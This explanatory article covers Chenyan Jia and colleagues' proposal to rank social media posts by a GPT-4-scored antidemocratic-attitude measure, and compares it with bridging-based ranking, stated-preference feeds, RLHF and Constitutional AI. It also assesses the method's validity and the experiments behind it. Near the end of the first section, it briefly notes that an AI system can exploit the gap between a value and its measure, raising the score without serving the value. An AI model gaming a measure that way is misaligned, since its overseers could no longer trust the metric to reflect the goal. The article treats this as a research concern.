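# Chenyan Jia's case for turning social-science measures into AI objectives

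## Jia's argument and how a survey scale becomes a ranking objective

Chenyan Jia is an assistant professor of journalism and computer science at Northeastern University in Boston. The university's profile *Chenyan Jia* lists how to align AI with human values among her research interests. According to the Khoury College of Computer Sciences' profile *Chenyan Jia*, she earned her doctorate in journalism and media at the University of Texas at Austin and joined Northeastern in 2023 after a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford.

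Jia and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, have proposed that social media platforms could rank posts partly by their likely effect on society, using measures that social scientists already have. An objective function is the quantity that an AI system is designed to maximize or minimize. On a social media feed, that quantity is mostly engagement, meaning observable behavior such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and time spent. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "societal objective function" for an objective derived from an established social-science construct. A construct is an abstract concept, such as social distrust, that researchers define and measure through agreed indicators. The team's first test case was hostility between Democrats and Republicans in the United States.

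### How a feed scores a post

A platform has far more posts to show than anyone will read, so software has to put them in order. For each candidate post, machine-learning models estimate how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. Twitter published its recommendation code in March 2023, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained the core of it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

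E(post) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Posts with a higher total go higher in the feed. Predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", has a large negative weight. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found the same weighted sum in the code that the company, now called X, released in 2025. Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" was a similar weighted combination of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. The predictions can be very specific. For example, Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* includes the likelihood that a user will click "Show more".

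People at the company choose the weights and change them often, so Twitter kept them outside the main code. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", because angry replies led the system to show people more of the same. He wrote, in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), that X had responded by boosting the reply predictor fifteenfold for posts from friends.

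### The argument

Pieced together from the group's two papers of 2023, the argument has four premises:

1. Feeds already embed values, and these mostly concern the individual user's experience.
2. Engagement data do not reveal harm to society.
3. Social scientists have spent decades making constructs such as distrust measurable.
4. Language models can now apply those measures to posts at the scale of a feed.

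If all four hold, a platform can make a societal value a direct objective of its ranking. Until now, it could only try to protect that value indirectly, such as by removing the worst posts.

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a commentary by thirteen researchers including Jia, is the fullest defence of the first premise. They define values as beliefs about desirable end states, and point out that any ranking encodes some notion of which content is good. They argue that personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation predominate in current feeds. They grant that platforms don't optimize only for engagement. Facebook, for example, surveyed users about particular posts and trained models to demote clickbait that people clicked on but disliked. But platforms still test each change to the algorithm mainly against metrics such as daily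 active users and sessions per day, which also describe individuals. Jia made the same complaint in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*: "In our daily life, social media has always been individually focused."

The premise that a feed must embed some values answers the objection that a "prodemocratic" feed would politicise a neutral machine. On this view, no feed is neutral; even a purely chronological one favours whoever posts most often. But the premise doesn't establish which values a platform should add.

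The case against relying on engagement rests on the second premise. A "like" is recorded the same way whether a political post is civil or hateful. Jia and colleagues argue that partisan animosity, meaning negative thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards the opposing party, may not show up in engagement at all, and that tuning a feed for engagement may even amplify it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a later field experiment on X, offers some support for the first possibility. In an exploratory analysis, hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, so a count of likes and shares could not have told them apart.

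Platforms can survey users instead of tracking their behavior, but surveys yield far less data than clicks do. Incentives are also a problem. Facebook once asked users which posts were "bad for the world" and tried ranking those posts lower. Bernstein and colleagues note that it dropped the change because people then used Facebook less.

Other research shows that engagement is a poor guide even to what users want for themselves. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined the feeds of X users whose personal values they had surveyed. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the study covered 715 people and 19 values, and X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. This evidence bears only indirectly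 on harm to society, because a user whose own values are hostile to the other party could be content with a feed that harms society. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that ranking political tweets by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but might also reinforce echo chambers. Better information about what individuals want therefore cannot fully replace a measure of effects on the group.

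The third premise is that engineers should look to the social sciences for such a measure. Researchers who study attitudes need different raters to score the same material the same way, so they write codebooks, which are detailed rules for scoring a text for a construct. Bernstein and colleagues imagine a large shared repository of tested models, built from such work, that any platform could use. They also admit that many well-supported theories were never meant for the range of material on social media and may need adjusting.

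The fourth premise is the only one about new technology, and it explains the argument's timing. Older classifiers needed a large set of labelled examples for each concept. A large language model can work from written instructions alone (zero-shot prompting), and a codebook is already a set of written instructions.

In *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a summary of the commentary for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, the group makes the bolder claim that feeds have "substantial slack". They say platforms could do better on several values at once, without sacrificing one for another, because nobody has modelled societal values directly. This is a conjecture about trade-offs, and it could be false even if all four premises are true.

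Jia developed this argument with co-authors. She and Michelle Lam, then a doctoral student at Stanford, contributed equally to the five-author paper that introduced the method. The commentary lists its thirteen authors alphabetically, so its claims belong to the group, and Jia shares equal credit for the field experiment with Tiziano Piccardi and Martin Saveski. Her individual statements are narrower. She described feeds to Northeastern Global News as individually focused and hoped that algorithms could have a "positive societal impact, like reducing affective polarization". In Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024), she called it "exciting news for industry" that such a feed apparently need not reduce engagement. Lam, not Jia, says in the same article that social media already embeds values, though often implicitly.

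### From survey scale to codebook

The commentary divides the method into four steps: choose a construct that measures the value of interest, translate it into an automated model, test the model against human ratings, and add it to the ranking algorithm.

For the first step, Jia and colleagues chose antidemocratic attitudes, a construct with eight variables that the social scientist Jan Voelkel and colleagues had used in a study of American partisans with 25 interventions and 32,059 participants. They chose it because it was broad and had recently been vetted in a large study. They do not claim that it is the only construct that matters or that their version is perfect.

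Voelkel and colleagues measured people's attitudes with surveys, which can ask a person how warmly she feels towards Republicans. A Facebook post can't answer survey questions, so Jia and colleagues rated each post by how far it would promote a given attitude in its audience. Two members of the team wrote a codebook for these ratings, based partly on the existing definitions and partly on what they noticed while reading posts. The table pairs the gist of a survey question for each variable with the features listed in the codebook for raters to look for.

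| Variable | What a survey asks a person | What a rater looks for in a post |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | How do you rate the other party's supporters? | Partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Should your party reject election results if it loses? | Support for such practices; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for partisan violence | Is violence justified if the other party wins more races? | Support for such violence; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
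| Support for undemocratic candidates | Would you vote for a candidate of your party who rejects defeat? | Support for such candidates; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Should politicians of both parties work together? | Name-calling or words that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
| Social distrust | Can you trust most people? | Name-calling or words that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
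| Social distance | Would you be comfortable with close friends in the other party? | Words that increase distrust, hate or prejudice; emotion or exaggeration; events that damage communities |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Did the other party's president win lawfully? | Partial facts or a one-sided stance; emotion or exaggeration |

"Emotion or exaggeration" appears in all eight rows of the right-hand column. The team derived it from reading posts, and no survey question covers it. The features listed for opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust are identical, although the two attitudes are quite different.

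### The prompt and the score

For each variable the team then turned the codebook entry into a prompt for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Take support for partisan violence. The prompt asks the model to rate a message from 1 to 3 and defines the variable as "willingness to use violent tactics against outpartisans", meaning supporters of the other party. It gives examples, among them threatening messages and online harassment, and then lists the three features in the table. A rule converts features into a rating:

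- 1 if the post has none of the three features;
- 2 if it does not support violence but does contain name-calling or emotion;
- 3 if it supports violence and also contains both name-calling and emotion.

Finally the prompt asks for a reason after the rating. The post itself follows as a separate piece of text.

The rule gives a rating of 2 for "support for partisan violence" to posts that do not support violence. A calm endorsement of violence without insults or exaggeration fits none of the rule's three cases, so the model has to choose a rating without guidance.

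A post's democratic attitude score is the sum of its eight ratings:

D(post) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈

Each rating is between 1 and 3, so the score runs from 8 to 24. The name is misleading, because a higher score means a post promotes antidemocratic attitudes more.

Suppose someone writes this invented post about an invented party: "The Purple Party traitors are DESTROYING this country. They doubled your taxes, and you can't trust a single one of them!" The post contains name-calling, emotion, words that reduce trust and a one-sided claim about taxes, so it gets a 3 on each of partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust and biased evaluation of facts. It doesn't support undemocratic practices or violence, but its insults and emotion earn it a 2 on each, for a subtotal of 16. The rules leave the other two scores open to judgment. The post backs no candidate, so 1 seems right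 for undemocratic candidates. It has hostile words and emotion but no damaging event, so 2 is reasonable for social distance. These scores bring the total to 19, though another careful rater could defend 21.

For the third step, the team took 405 political posts from a pool of 10,000 that had appeared on public Facebook pages in January 2023, sampling across high and low engagement. Two researchers scored all of them by hand. The team used 205 of the posts to refine the wording of the prompts and held back the other 200 to compare GPT-4's ratings with the human ones. The total scores matched well, but some of the individual variables did not.

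### Putting the score into a feed

The fourth step, integration, can take different forms. One feed that Jia and colleagues tested used downranking, which moves a post lower in a feed without deleting it. Participants scrolled through 60 political posts on a mock site called PolitiFeed. The score alone set the order, with the lowest-scoring posts at the top and the highest at the bottom. Two other versions ranked posts by engagement but either blurred the high-scoring posts behind a warning or replaced them with prodemocratic ones.

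In the field experiment on X, by contrast, Piccardi and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of the eight factors was present in a political post, giving a count from 0 to 8. A browser extension then moved posts down the participant's feed if they had four or more factors, and otherwise left X's ranking unchanged. "We didn't remove anything," Jia told Northeastern Global News, citing possible worries about censorship.

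A platform that adopted the idea would probably do neither. Bernstein and colleagues observe that platforms already assign weights to the parts of their ranking models, and that a societal objective fits into this arrangement as one more part. In its simplest form the ranking would be the engagement sum minus a penalty:

S(post) = E(post) − λ × D(post)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much predicted engagement the platform will give up to avoid one point of democratic attitude score. Three posts with made-up engagement figures illustrate its effect. The first is the attack on the Purple Party, which scores 19. The second argues passionately for a tax plan without insulting anyone, and its emotion and one-sided stance alone bring it to about 15. The third lists polling station opening hours and scores the minimum of 8.

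| Post | E | D | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the Purple Party | 9 | 19 | 9.0 | 1.4 | −2.4 | −10.0 |
| Plea for a tax plan | 8 | 15 | 8.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −7.0 |
| Polling-station hours | 3 | 8 | 3.0 | −0.2 | −1.8 | −5.0 |
| **Order in the feed** | | | attack, plea, hours | plea, attack, hours | plea, hours, attack | hours, plea, attack |

With no penalty, the attack ranks first. At a penalty of 0.4 it drops below the plea, and at 0.6 it also drops below the polling hours. At 1 the plea falls below the polling hours too, which gives the same order as sorting by democratic attitude score alone. The feed on PolitiFeed therefore corresponds to a penalty so heavy that engagement no longer affects the ranking. A company that depends on engagement would surely choose a much lighter penalty, but neither experiment tested a weighted sum like this.

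The researchers did not train an AI system to reduce antidemocratic attitudes, though the term "objective function" may suggest that they did. They used GPT-4 as OpenAI supplied it, adjusted only the wording of their prompts, and reordered existing posts by the resulting scores. Each score is a judgement, made from the text alone, about what a post would do to its audience, and later changes in readers' attitudes did not affect it. Jia and colleagues do suggest training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the large one's ratings, since running a large model on every post is expensive. Even that model would only learn to copy ratings based on the codebook. Training a ranking system against the score itself would be a further and riskier step. Bernstein and colleagues warn that there is always a gap between a value and its measure, and that an AI system can exploit the gap by improving the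 measure without improving the value.

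## Bridging-based ranking and other ways to align AI with values

Jia and colleagues take their standard from social scientists. Others working on the same problem think it should come from other sources, such as the approval of opposing groups or the wishes of each user.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) make the fullest case for it in *Bridging Systems*. They argue that because attention brings politicians votes and news outlets money, a feed that ranks by engagement gives both a reason to be inflammatory, which they call a "bias toward division". A feed that rewarded people for winning over the other side would give the same politicians a reason to try. Bridging does not aim to end conflict or move everyone to the centre, and a left-wing reader can approve of a conservative's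 post as fair while rejecting its conclusion.

On this view, users supply the standard for ranking posts, so nobody at a platform or a university has to decide which ones are good for democracy. A majority can't impose its taste because approval has to come from each group. The method can also work from patterns of reactions without analyzing the text, which makes it easier to use across languages. Harvard's Ash Center argues in a policy brief that bridging should replace engagement-based or chronological feeds as the default.

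*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* describes a simple version, in which the 2025 paper scores each comment by its lowest approval rate in any group. With two groups, A and B, that gives:

B(post) = min(p_A, p_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of each group that approve. A post that pleases 95% of group A and 10% of group B scores 0.10, while one that pleases 60% of each scores 0.60. The scoring requires defined groups, which researchers can set in advance or software can find in voting data, as the online consultation tool Polis does. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes using such scores with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

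### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones the public sees. The algorithm does not rank the feed, so its record is only indirect evidence of how bridging would work there.

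The algorithm's designers at Twitter, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, wanted to avoid publishing notes that were popular only because they suited the people who happened to rate them. Their model predicts every rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + (f_rater × f_note)

- μ is the baseline, or how generous raters are overall.
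- i_rater is how lenient this particular rater is.
- i_note is how helpful the note seems once leniency and viewpoint are accounted for.
- f_rater × f_note is the viewpoint match. Each rater and each note has a position on a line, and the product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

No one enters raters' politics into the software. It adjusts all these numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings, which places raters who judge the same notes alike near each other on the line. Only the note term then counts towards publication, and in the 2022 version it had to be at least 0.40. X has since added more models and checks.

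Suppose the software places camp A at +1 and camp B at −1, the baseline is 0.3, and all raters are equally lenient. A hundred people rate each of two notes.

| | Camp A | Camp B | Share "helpful" | Note's position (f) | Note term (i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90 raters, all "helpful" | 10 raters, all "not helpful" | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note 2 | 50 raters, 40 "helpful" | 50 raters, 40 "helpful" | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

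For Note 1, the model has to predict 1 for camp A and 0 for camp B, so 0.3 + i + f = 1 and 0.3 + i − f = 0, which gives i = 0.2 and f = 0.5. For Note 2, the average rating is 0.8 in both camps, so the viewpoint term f is 0 and the note term i is 0.5. Note 1 would win a simple vote, but only Note 2 passes the threshold.

If nobody from camp B had rated Note 1, any i and f that add up to 0.7 would fit the ratings. The fitting procedure chooses between them by penalizing large numbers, and Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty five times heavier on the note term, i, than on the viewpoint term, f. The note term comes out at about 0.12, so the model attributes one-sided approval mostly to viewpoint until the other camp rates the note.

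There is good evidence that this works better than counting votes. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this type of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a supermajority vote. Republicans found the model's notes more helpful than the alternatives by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three.

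The model's single line is a weak point. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely split left from right, X published 71.5% of those that split raters least along the second divide and 11.7% of those that split them most. Adding a second line to the model would not by itself get the unpublished notes published, because designers would still have to decide which divides a note needs to bridge.

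Bridging may also favour bland content. Ovadya and Thorburn themselves worry that it could promote cat videos, which please everyone but don't improve political discussion. Community Notes data give this worry some support, as X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 6.7% of those about immigration. Bridging doesn't seem to favour vague statements, though. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no significant link between a statement's ambiguity and its bridging score in four sets of Polis data. A more serious problem is that left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, and a post expressing it could get a high bridging score.

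### What users say they want

Supporters of ranking by stated preference want platforms to ask users what they value and to build the feed from the answers, because a survey answer can capture what someone wants on reflection, while a click may be an impulse. This approach doesn't require outside experts to supply any values.

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested the idea in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected ten tweets from the engagement-based feed and ten from a chronological feed, made up of the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one and scored the answers 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. Users liked the political tweets in the engagement-based feed less than those in the chronological feed. The team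 also simulated a feed from each user's ten highest-scoring tweets.

The simulated feed was less hostile than the engagement-based one, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other party and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so users mostly wanted fewer insults aimed at their own side. The pool was small, about twenty tweets per user, and a platform with more to choose from could perhaps find civil tweets from the other party that users would welcome.

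Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other party, and compared this to Jia's approach. The change greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side. With only three possible scores, ties must have been common, so the tie-break could affect the order of many tweets.

### Values that users choose

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave each user sliders for 19 values, including caring, tradition and achievement. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which also maps which values tend to conflict. That map is the theory's main appeal for the team, because any ranking has to favour some values at the expense of others and users can make the trade-off themselves.

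GPT-4o rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted sum, as engagement-based feeds do. If a user sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and everything else to 0, a post that scores 6 on caring and 2 on achievement gets 6 − 1 = 5.

In one experiment, 141 people saw their ordinary X feed beside a version ranked by a value they held strongly. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time; guessing would have given 50%. A second experiment found that the feed was harder to recognize when people adjusted several values at once. These results show that the feed reflects the values users choose, but not that it makes anyone better off. Users can turn dominance up and tolerance down, so the results also don't show that the feed is good for other people.

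*Alexandria* (2025) offers a longer list of values, with 78 dimensions according to *The Ranking Effect* (2025), including wisdom and usefulness. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that it leaves out the relationships between values and so gives users less help with trade-offs. Both systems are much like Jia's, since they also use language models to detect values in posts. The main difference is that users set the weights.

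### Human feedback and written principles

Jia and colleagues say they want to extend two methods that developers use to steer language models. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better answer in each pair, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. The method's great advantage is that people can often recognize a good answer without being able to define one.

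The second is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed. The developers write down principles, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using them, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. An AI judge then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, replacing much of the human comparison. Outsiders can read the principles and argue with them, which is hard to do with thousands of individual ratings.

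Jia's codebook, like the constitution in Constitutional AI, is a written standard that a language model applies. But Constitutional AI changes how a model behaves, while Jia's method only sorts posts that people have already written. Jia's codebook also starts from a construct that researchers have tested, whereas developers can write any principles they like into a constitution. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that language models remain inclined towards Western or left-leaning values despite training methods like Constitutional AI. If the model that rates posts has a political lean, its scores may too.

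### Four points of comparison

| Approach | Who supplies the standard? | What data does it need? | What happens when groups disagree? | How can it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal objective function | Social scientists and whoever picks the construct | A codebook, plus human ratings to check the model | One codebook applies to everyone | The construct is hard to defend, or the score misses it |
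| Bridging | Users on each side of a divide | Reactions from every side, real or predicted | Disputed content sinks | Bland content or shared prejudice rises; the model misses a divide |
| Stated preference | Each user | Survey answers, or predictions of them | Each user gets a different feed | Users screen out the other side |
| User-chosen values | Each user, from a researcher's list | Value scores for posts and weights from users | Each user makes a separate trade-off | The weights ignore effects on other people |
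| Human feedback | Raters and the developers who instruct them | Many comparisons of answers | Pooled ratings tend to favour the larger group | Answers please raters without being good |
| Constitutional AI | The authors of the principles | Written principles and a model that can apply them | The authors decide, or leave it to the model | Principles are vague, or the AI judge is biased |

Jia's method and bridging differ most in how they treat disagreement. Bridging would demote a calm, accurate report of a court ruling that one party hates, because half the audience disapproves. Jia's score should not demote it, since the report contains no insults or exaggeration. Bridging in effect lets either side veto a statement, whether or not it is true. But it spares the platform from having to defend its own judgment of a post, whereas with a codebook the losing side can always question who wrote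 it.

A language model can score a post before anyone has seen it, but bridging-based ranking has to wait for people's reactions or predict them. Small communities may never supply enough reactions. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among more than 2.3 million.

### Combining bridging with a construct

A platform doesn't have to choose between bridging-based ranking and Jia's democratic attitude score. Ovadya and Thorburn define bridging by its goal of mutual understanding and trust across divides, and cross-party approval is only one possible signal of it. They also suggest classifiers that detect contempt in a text, and survey questions about partisan animosity and support for partisan violence, taken from the same large study from which Jia took her construct. In this broad sense, the democratic attitude score is also a bridging signal.

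The simplest combination adds a bonus for cross-party approval to the weighted sum of engagement and democratic attitude score:

S(post) = E(post) + β × B(post) − λ × D(post)

β (beta) sets how much cross-party approval is worth. Each signal can catch some things that the other misses. A cruel joke about a disgraced politician may amuse both parties, but its name-calling raises D. A calm falsehood that only one party believes may have a fairly low D, but the other party's disapproval keeps B down.

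Both signals can favour bland posts, so combining them could make a feed blander than either would alone. For example, a cat video might have a B of 0.9 and the minimum D of 8, while a passionate plea for a tax plan might have a B of 0.2 and a D of 15. Both terms would favour the cat video. One remedy is to let political posts compete only with other political posts.

### What the field tests can tell us

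*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers, including one with that remedy, on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. The six-month study had 9,386 participants, and a browser extension altered the feeds of those in the treatment groups. Averaged over all five rankers, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree feeling thermometer. Both effects were small, and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

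The Diverse Approval ranker replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both the average Democrat and the average Republican would value. On its own it had no statistically significant effect on polarization, and it reduced time spent on X. But it relied on the model's predictions rather than actual votes from Democrats and Republicans, so this was not a test of bridging as Community Notes practises it.

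Another ranker, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", was closer to Jia's approach than its name suggests because its classifiers scored the text of each post, rewarding qualities such as compassion and reasoning and penalizing insults and moral outrage. It reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, while a version without the penalties had no significant effect. The difference between the two versions was too uncertain to show that penalizing hostile content, which Jia emphasizes, made the ranker more effective. Inserting news from a balanced set of outlets, without scoring for hostility, reduced polarization by a similar 0.044 standard deviations.

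None of the five rankers in the Challenge used Jia's construct, and Jia and colleagues compared their feeds with ideologically balanced and chronological ones but not with a bridging feed. The closest available comparison is between the Challenge and the group's own ten-day field experiment on X, which Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. In that experiment, changing exposure to hostile posts shifted warmth towards the other party by about two degrees. Stray and colleagues regard this as similar to their 1.5 degrees, but their figure measures the gap between the parties and comes from a much longer study, so the two results don't show that Jia's construct beat bridging.

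A proper comparison would need a large sample, because the Challenge could not detect differences among its five rankers with 1,300 to 1,450 people per ranker. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, members of the team are now building feeds of this kind for the social network Bluesky. Users there will choose their own feeds, so a fair comparison would still require assigning them to feeds at random.

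## Whether the measures stay valid and what the experiments show

Jia's method works only if GPT-4 rates posts the way people do, the ratings capture antidemocratic attitudes, and reordering a feed by those ratings changes something that matters to a democracy. Jia and her co-authors have good evidence that GPT-4's total scores match those of human raters, but weaker evidence for the other two conditions.

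### Agreement with human raters

Jia and colleagues report that the two researchers who scored the 405 Facebook posts by hand agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .895 for the total score (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But both raters belonged to the team and had written the codebook, so this shows only that people who know the rules well apply them consistently. An outsider, or a committed Republican or Democrat, might score the same posts differently.

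In Study 2, GPT-4 rated the 200 posts that the team had held back. Its total scores had a rank correlation of .75 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical order, and differed from them by about 1.2 points on average. GPT-3.5, an older model, did about as well. The results varied much more across individual variables.

| Variable | Alpha, two human raters | Alpha, GPT-4 and humans | GPT-4's accuracy |
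|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | .889 | .806 | 90.5% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | .798 | −.093 | 72.5% |
| Support for partisan violence | .697 | .730 | 90.0% |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | .798 | .321 | 97.5% |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | .810 | .689 | 89.0% |
| Social distrust | .775 | .608 | 79.0% |
| Social distance | .807 | .685 | 77.5% |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | .756 | .507 | 56.0% |

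On support for undemocratic practices, agreement was slightly worse than chance. The human raters gave 99% of the posts the lowest rating, so a program that always gave that rating would have been 99% accurate. GPT-4 was 72.5% accurate, so it rated at least 53 of the 200 posts too high.

The disagreement may come more from the codebook than from the model. Like the rule for partisan violence, the rule for this variable gives a 2 for name-calling or emotion alone. GPT-4 probably followed the rule, while the human raters seem to have ignored it and given a 1. The rule for undemocratic candidates does not give a 2 for tone alone, and GPT-4 matched the human rating on that variable 97.5% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement on partisan violence was good despite the same flaw. But if it is partly right, a more capable model would not fix the problem, since it would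 follow the faulty rule at least as closely.

Jia and colleagues reply that the variables with poor agreement hardly affect the total, because almost every post gets the lowest human rating on them. That is a fair defence of the total score, but only about two of the 200 posts showed any support for undemocratic practices, far too few to tell whether GPT-4 can recognize such a post.

### What the score measures

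Raters can agree perfectly on a score that measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is meant to measure, and here the codebook has a more basic problem. Because emotion counts towards all eight variables and name-calling towards six, tone can outweigh substance, as two invented posts show:

- "Purple Party crooks make me SICK!" gets a 3 for partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust, and a 2 for undemocratic practices, violence and biased facts. With a 1 for undemocratic candidates and a 2 for social distance, where the rules leave room for judgment, the total is 18.
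- "If our party loses in November, it should not accept the result" contains no insult and no emotion. The rule for undemocratic practices has the same gap as the rule for violence, with no rating for a calm endorsement. Suppose a rater gives it a 3 anyway, adds a 2 for its one-sided stance and gives a 1 for everything else. The total is 11.

On this scale, a call to reject an election result rates as less harmful than a rude outburst or the passionate plea for a tax plan, which scored about 15. A feed that showed the lowest-scoring posts first would put the call to reject the election near the top.

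Data from X support the same conclusion. Piccardi and colleagues found that four of the eight factors tended to appear together: partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts. Support for undemocratic practices, partisan violence and undemocratic candidates formed a separate cluster. Because the field experiment moved any post with at least four factors, a post could reach the threshold through hostility alone, without supporting anything undemocratic. About a third of the political posts participants saw before the intervention reached the threshold.

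Hostility between parties is still worth measuring, and reducing it was the team's stated goal. If a platform wants only to reduce hostility, a score that mostly tracks tone may work well. But the score's name implies that it measures more than hostility. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and they recommend balancing the score against other values.

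### The PolitiFeed experiments

Each score is in effect a prediction about readers, and the experiments test such predictions only for whole feeds. In Study 1, in March 2023, Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to seven groups. Six groups read the 60 posts on PolitiFeed, which took about seven minutes on average, and one group saw no feed. Everyone then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, which the team reversed so that higher numbers in the table mean more animosity.

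| Group | Average animosity (0–100) | Difference from engagement feed | Effect size (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | 70.1 | −8.1 | −.40 | <.001 |
| Downranking | 73.3 | −5.0 | −.25 | .02 |
| Chronological | 73.6 | −4.8 | −.23 | .02 |
| Remove and replace | 74.4 | −4.5 | −.20 | .04 |
| Content warnings | 75.0 | −3.2 | −.18 | .10 |
| Ideologically balanced | 77.5 | −1.0 | −.06 | .65 |
| Engagement | 78.7 | – | – | – |

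The differences come from a model that adjusts for party, so they don't exactly equal the gaps between the averages. The effect size d is the difference measured in standard deviations, and a d of .25 is small.

Downranking reduced animosity by five points compared with the engagement feed, but so did the chronological feed, which requires neither a codebook nor a language model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that engagement-based ranking may be the main danger. They add that platforms tend to prefer ranking they can control, and that downranking would let platforms keep that control. People who saw no feed had the lowest average animosity, although the difference from the downranking group was not significant. Downranking therefore probably made the feed less harmful, but there is no sign that it reduced animosity more than seeing no feed at all.

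The team made 21 comparisons between pairs of groups, and with that many, about one will look significant by chance. The paper describes a Bonferroni correction, which guards against this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons, but the printed values do not fit that description. For downranking, a difference of 4.97 with a standard error of 2.11 gives a p-value of about .02 without any correction. Correcting for all 21 comparisons would raise it to about .39, and correcting for just the six the team had predicted would raise it to about .11. No difference between two feeds would remain significant.

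Study 1 alone is weak evidence, but Study 3 makes the case much stronger. In June 2023 the team recruited 558 new participants and compared the engagement feed with two downranking feeds, one using human scores and the other GPT-4's. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with human scores and 69.3 with GPT-4's. The effect sizes were −.27 and −.25, and the p-values of .02 and .036 are consistent with a corrected test. The difference was about five points in two separate samples, so the effect is probably real, at least in the minutes after reading. In both studies the effect came mainly from people with weak party ties, though the team had not planned that analysis.

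Study 3 had no chronological feed, so it can't show whether the score has any effect beyond that of dropping engagement-based ranking. The team also did not try to replicate Study 1's result on support for undemocratic practices, because Study 1 had found no effect. Average support in Study 1 was only 15.6 out of 100, which left little room for it to fall.

Time spent on the feed did not differ significantly in either study. But the team had asked participants to read all 60 posts, so this is weak evidence about how long people would choose to stay.

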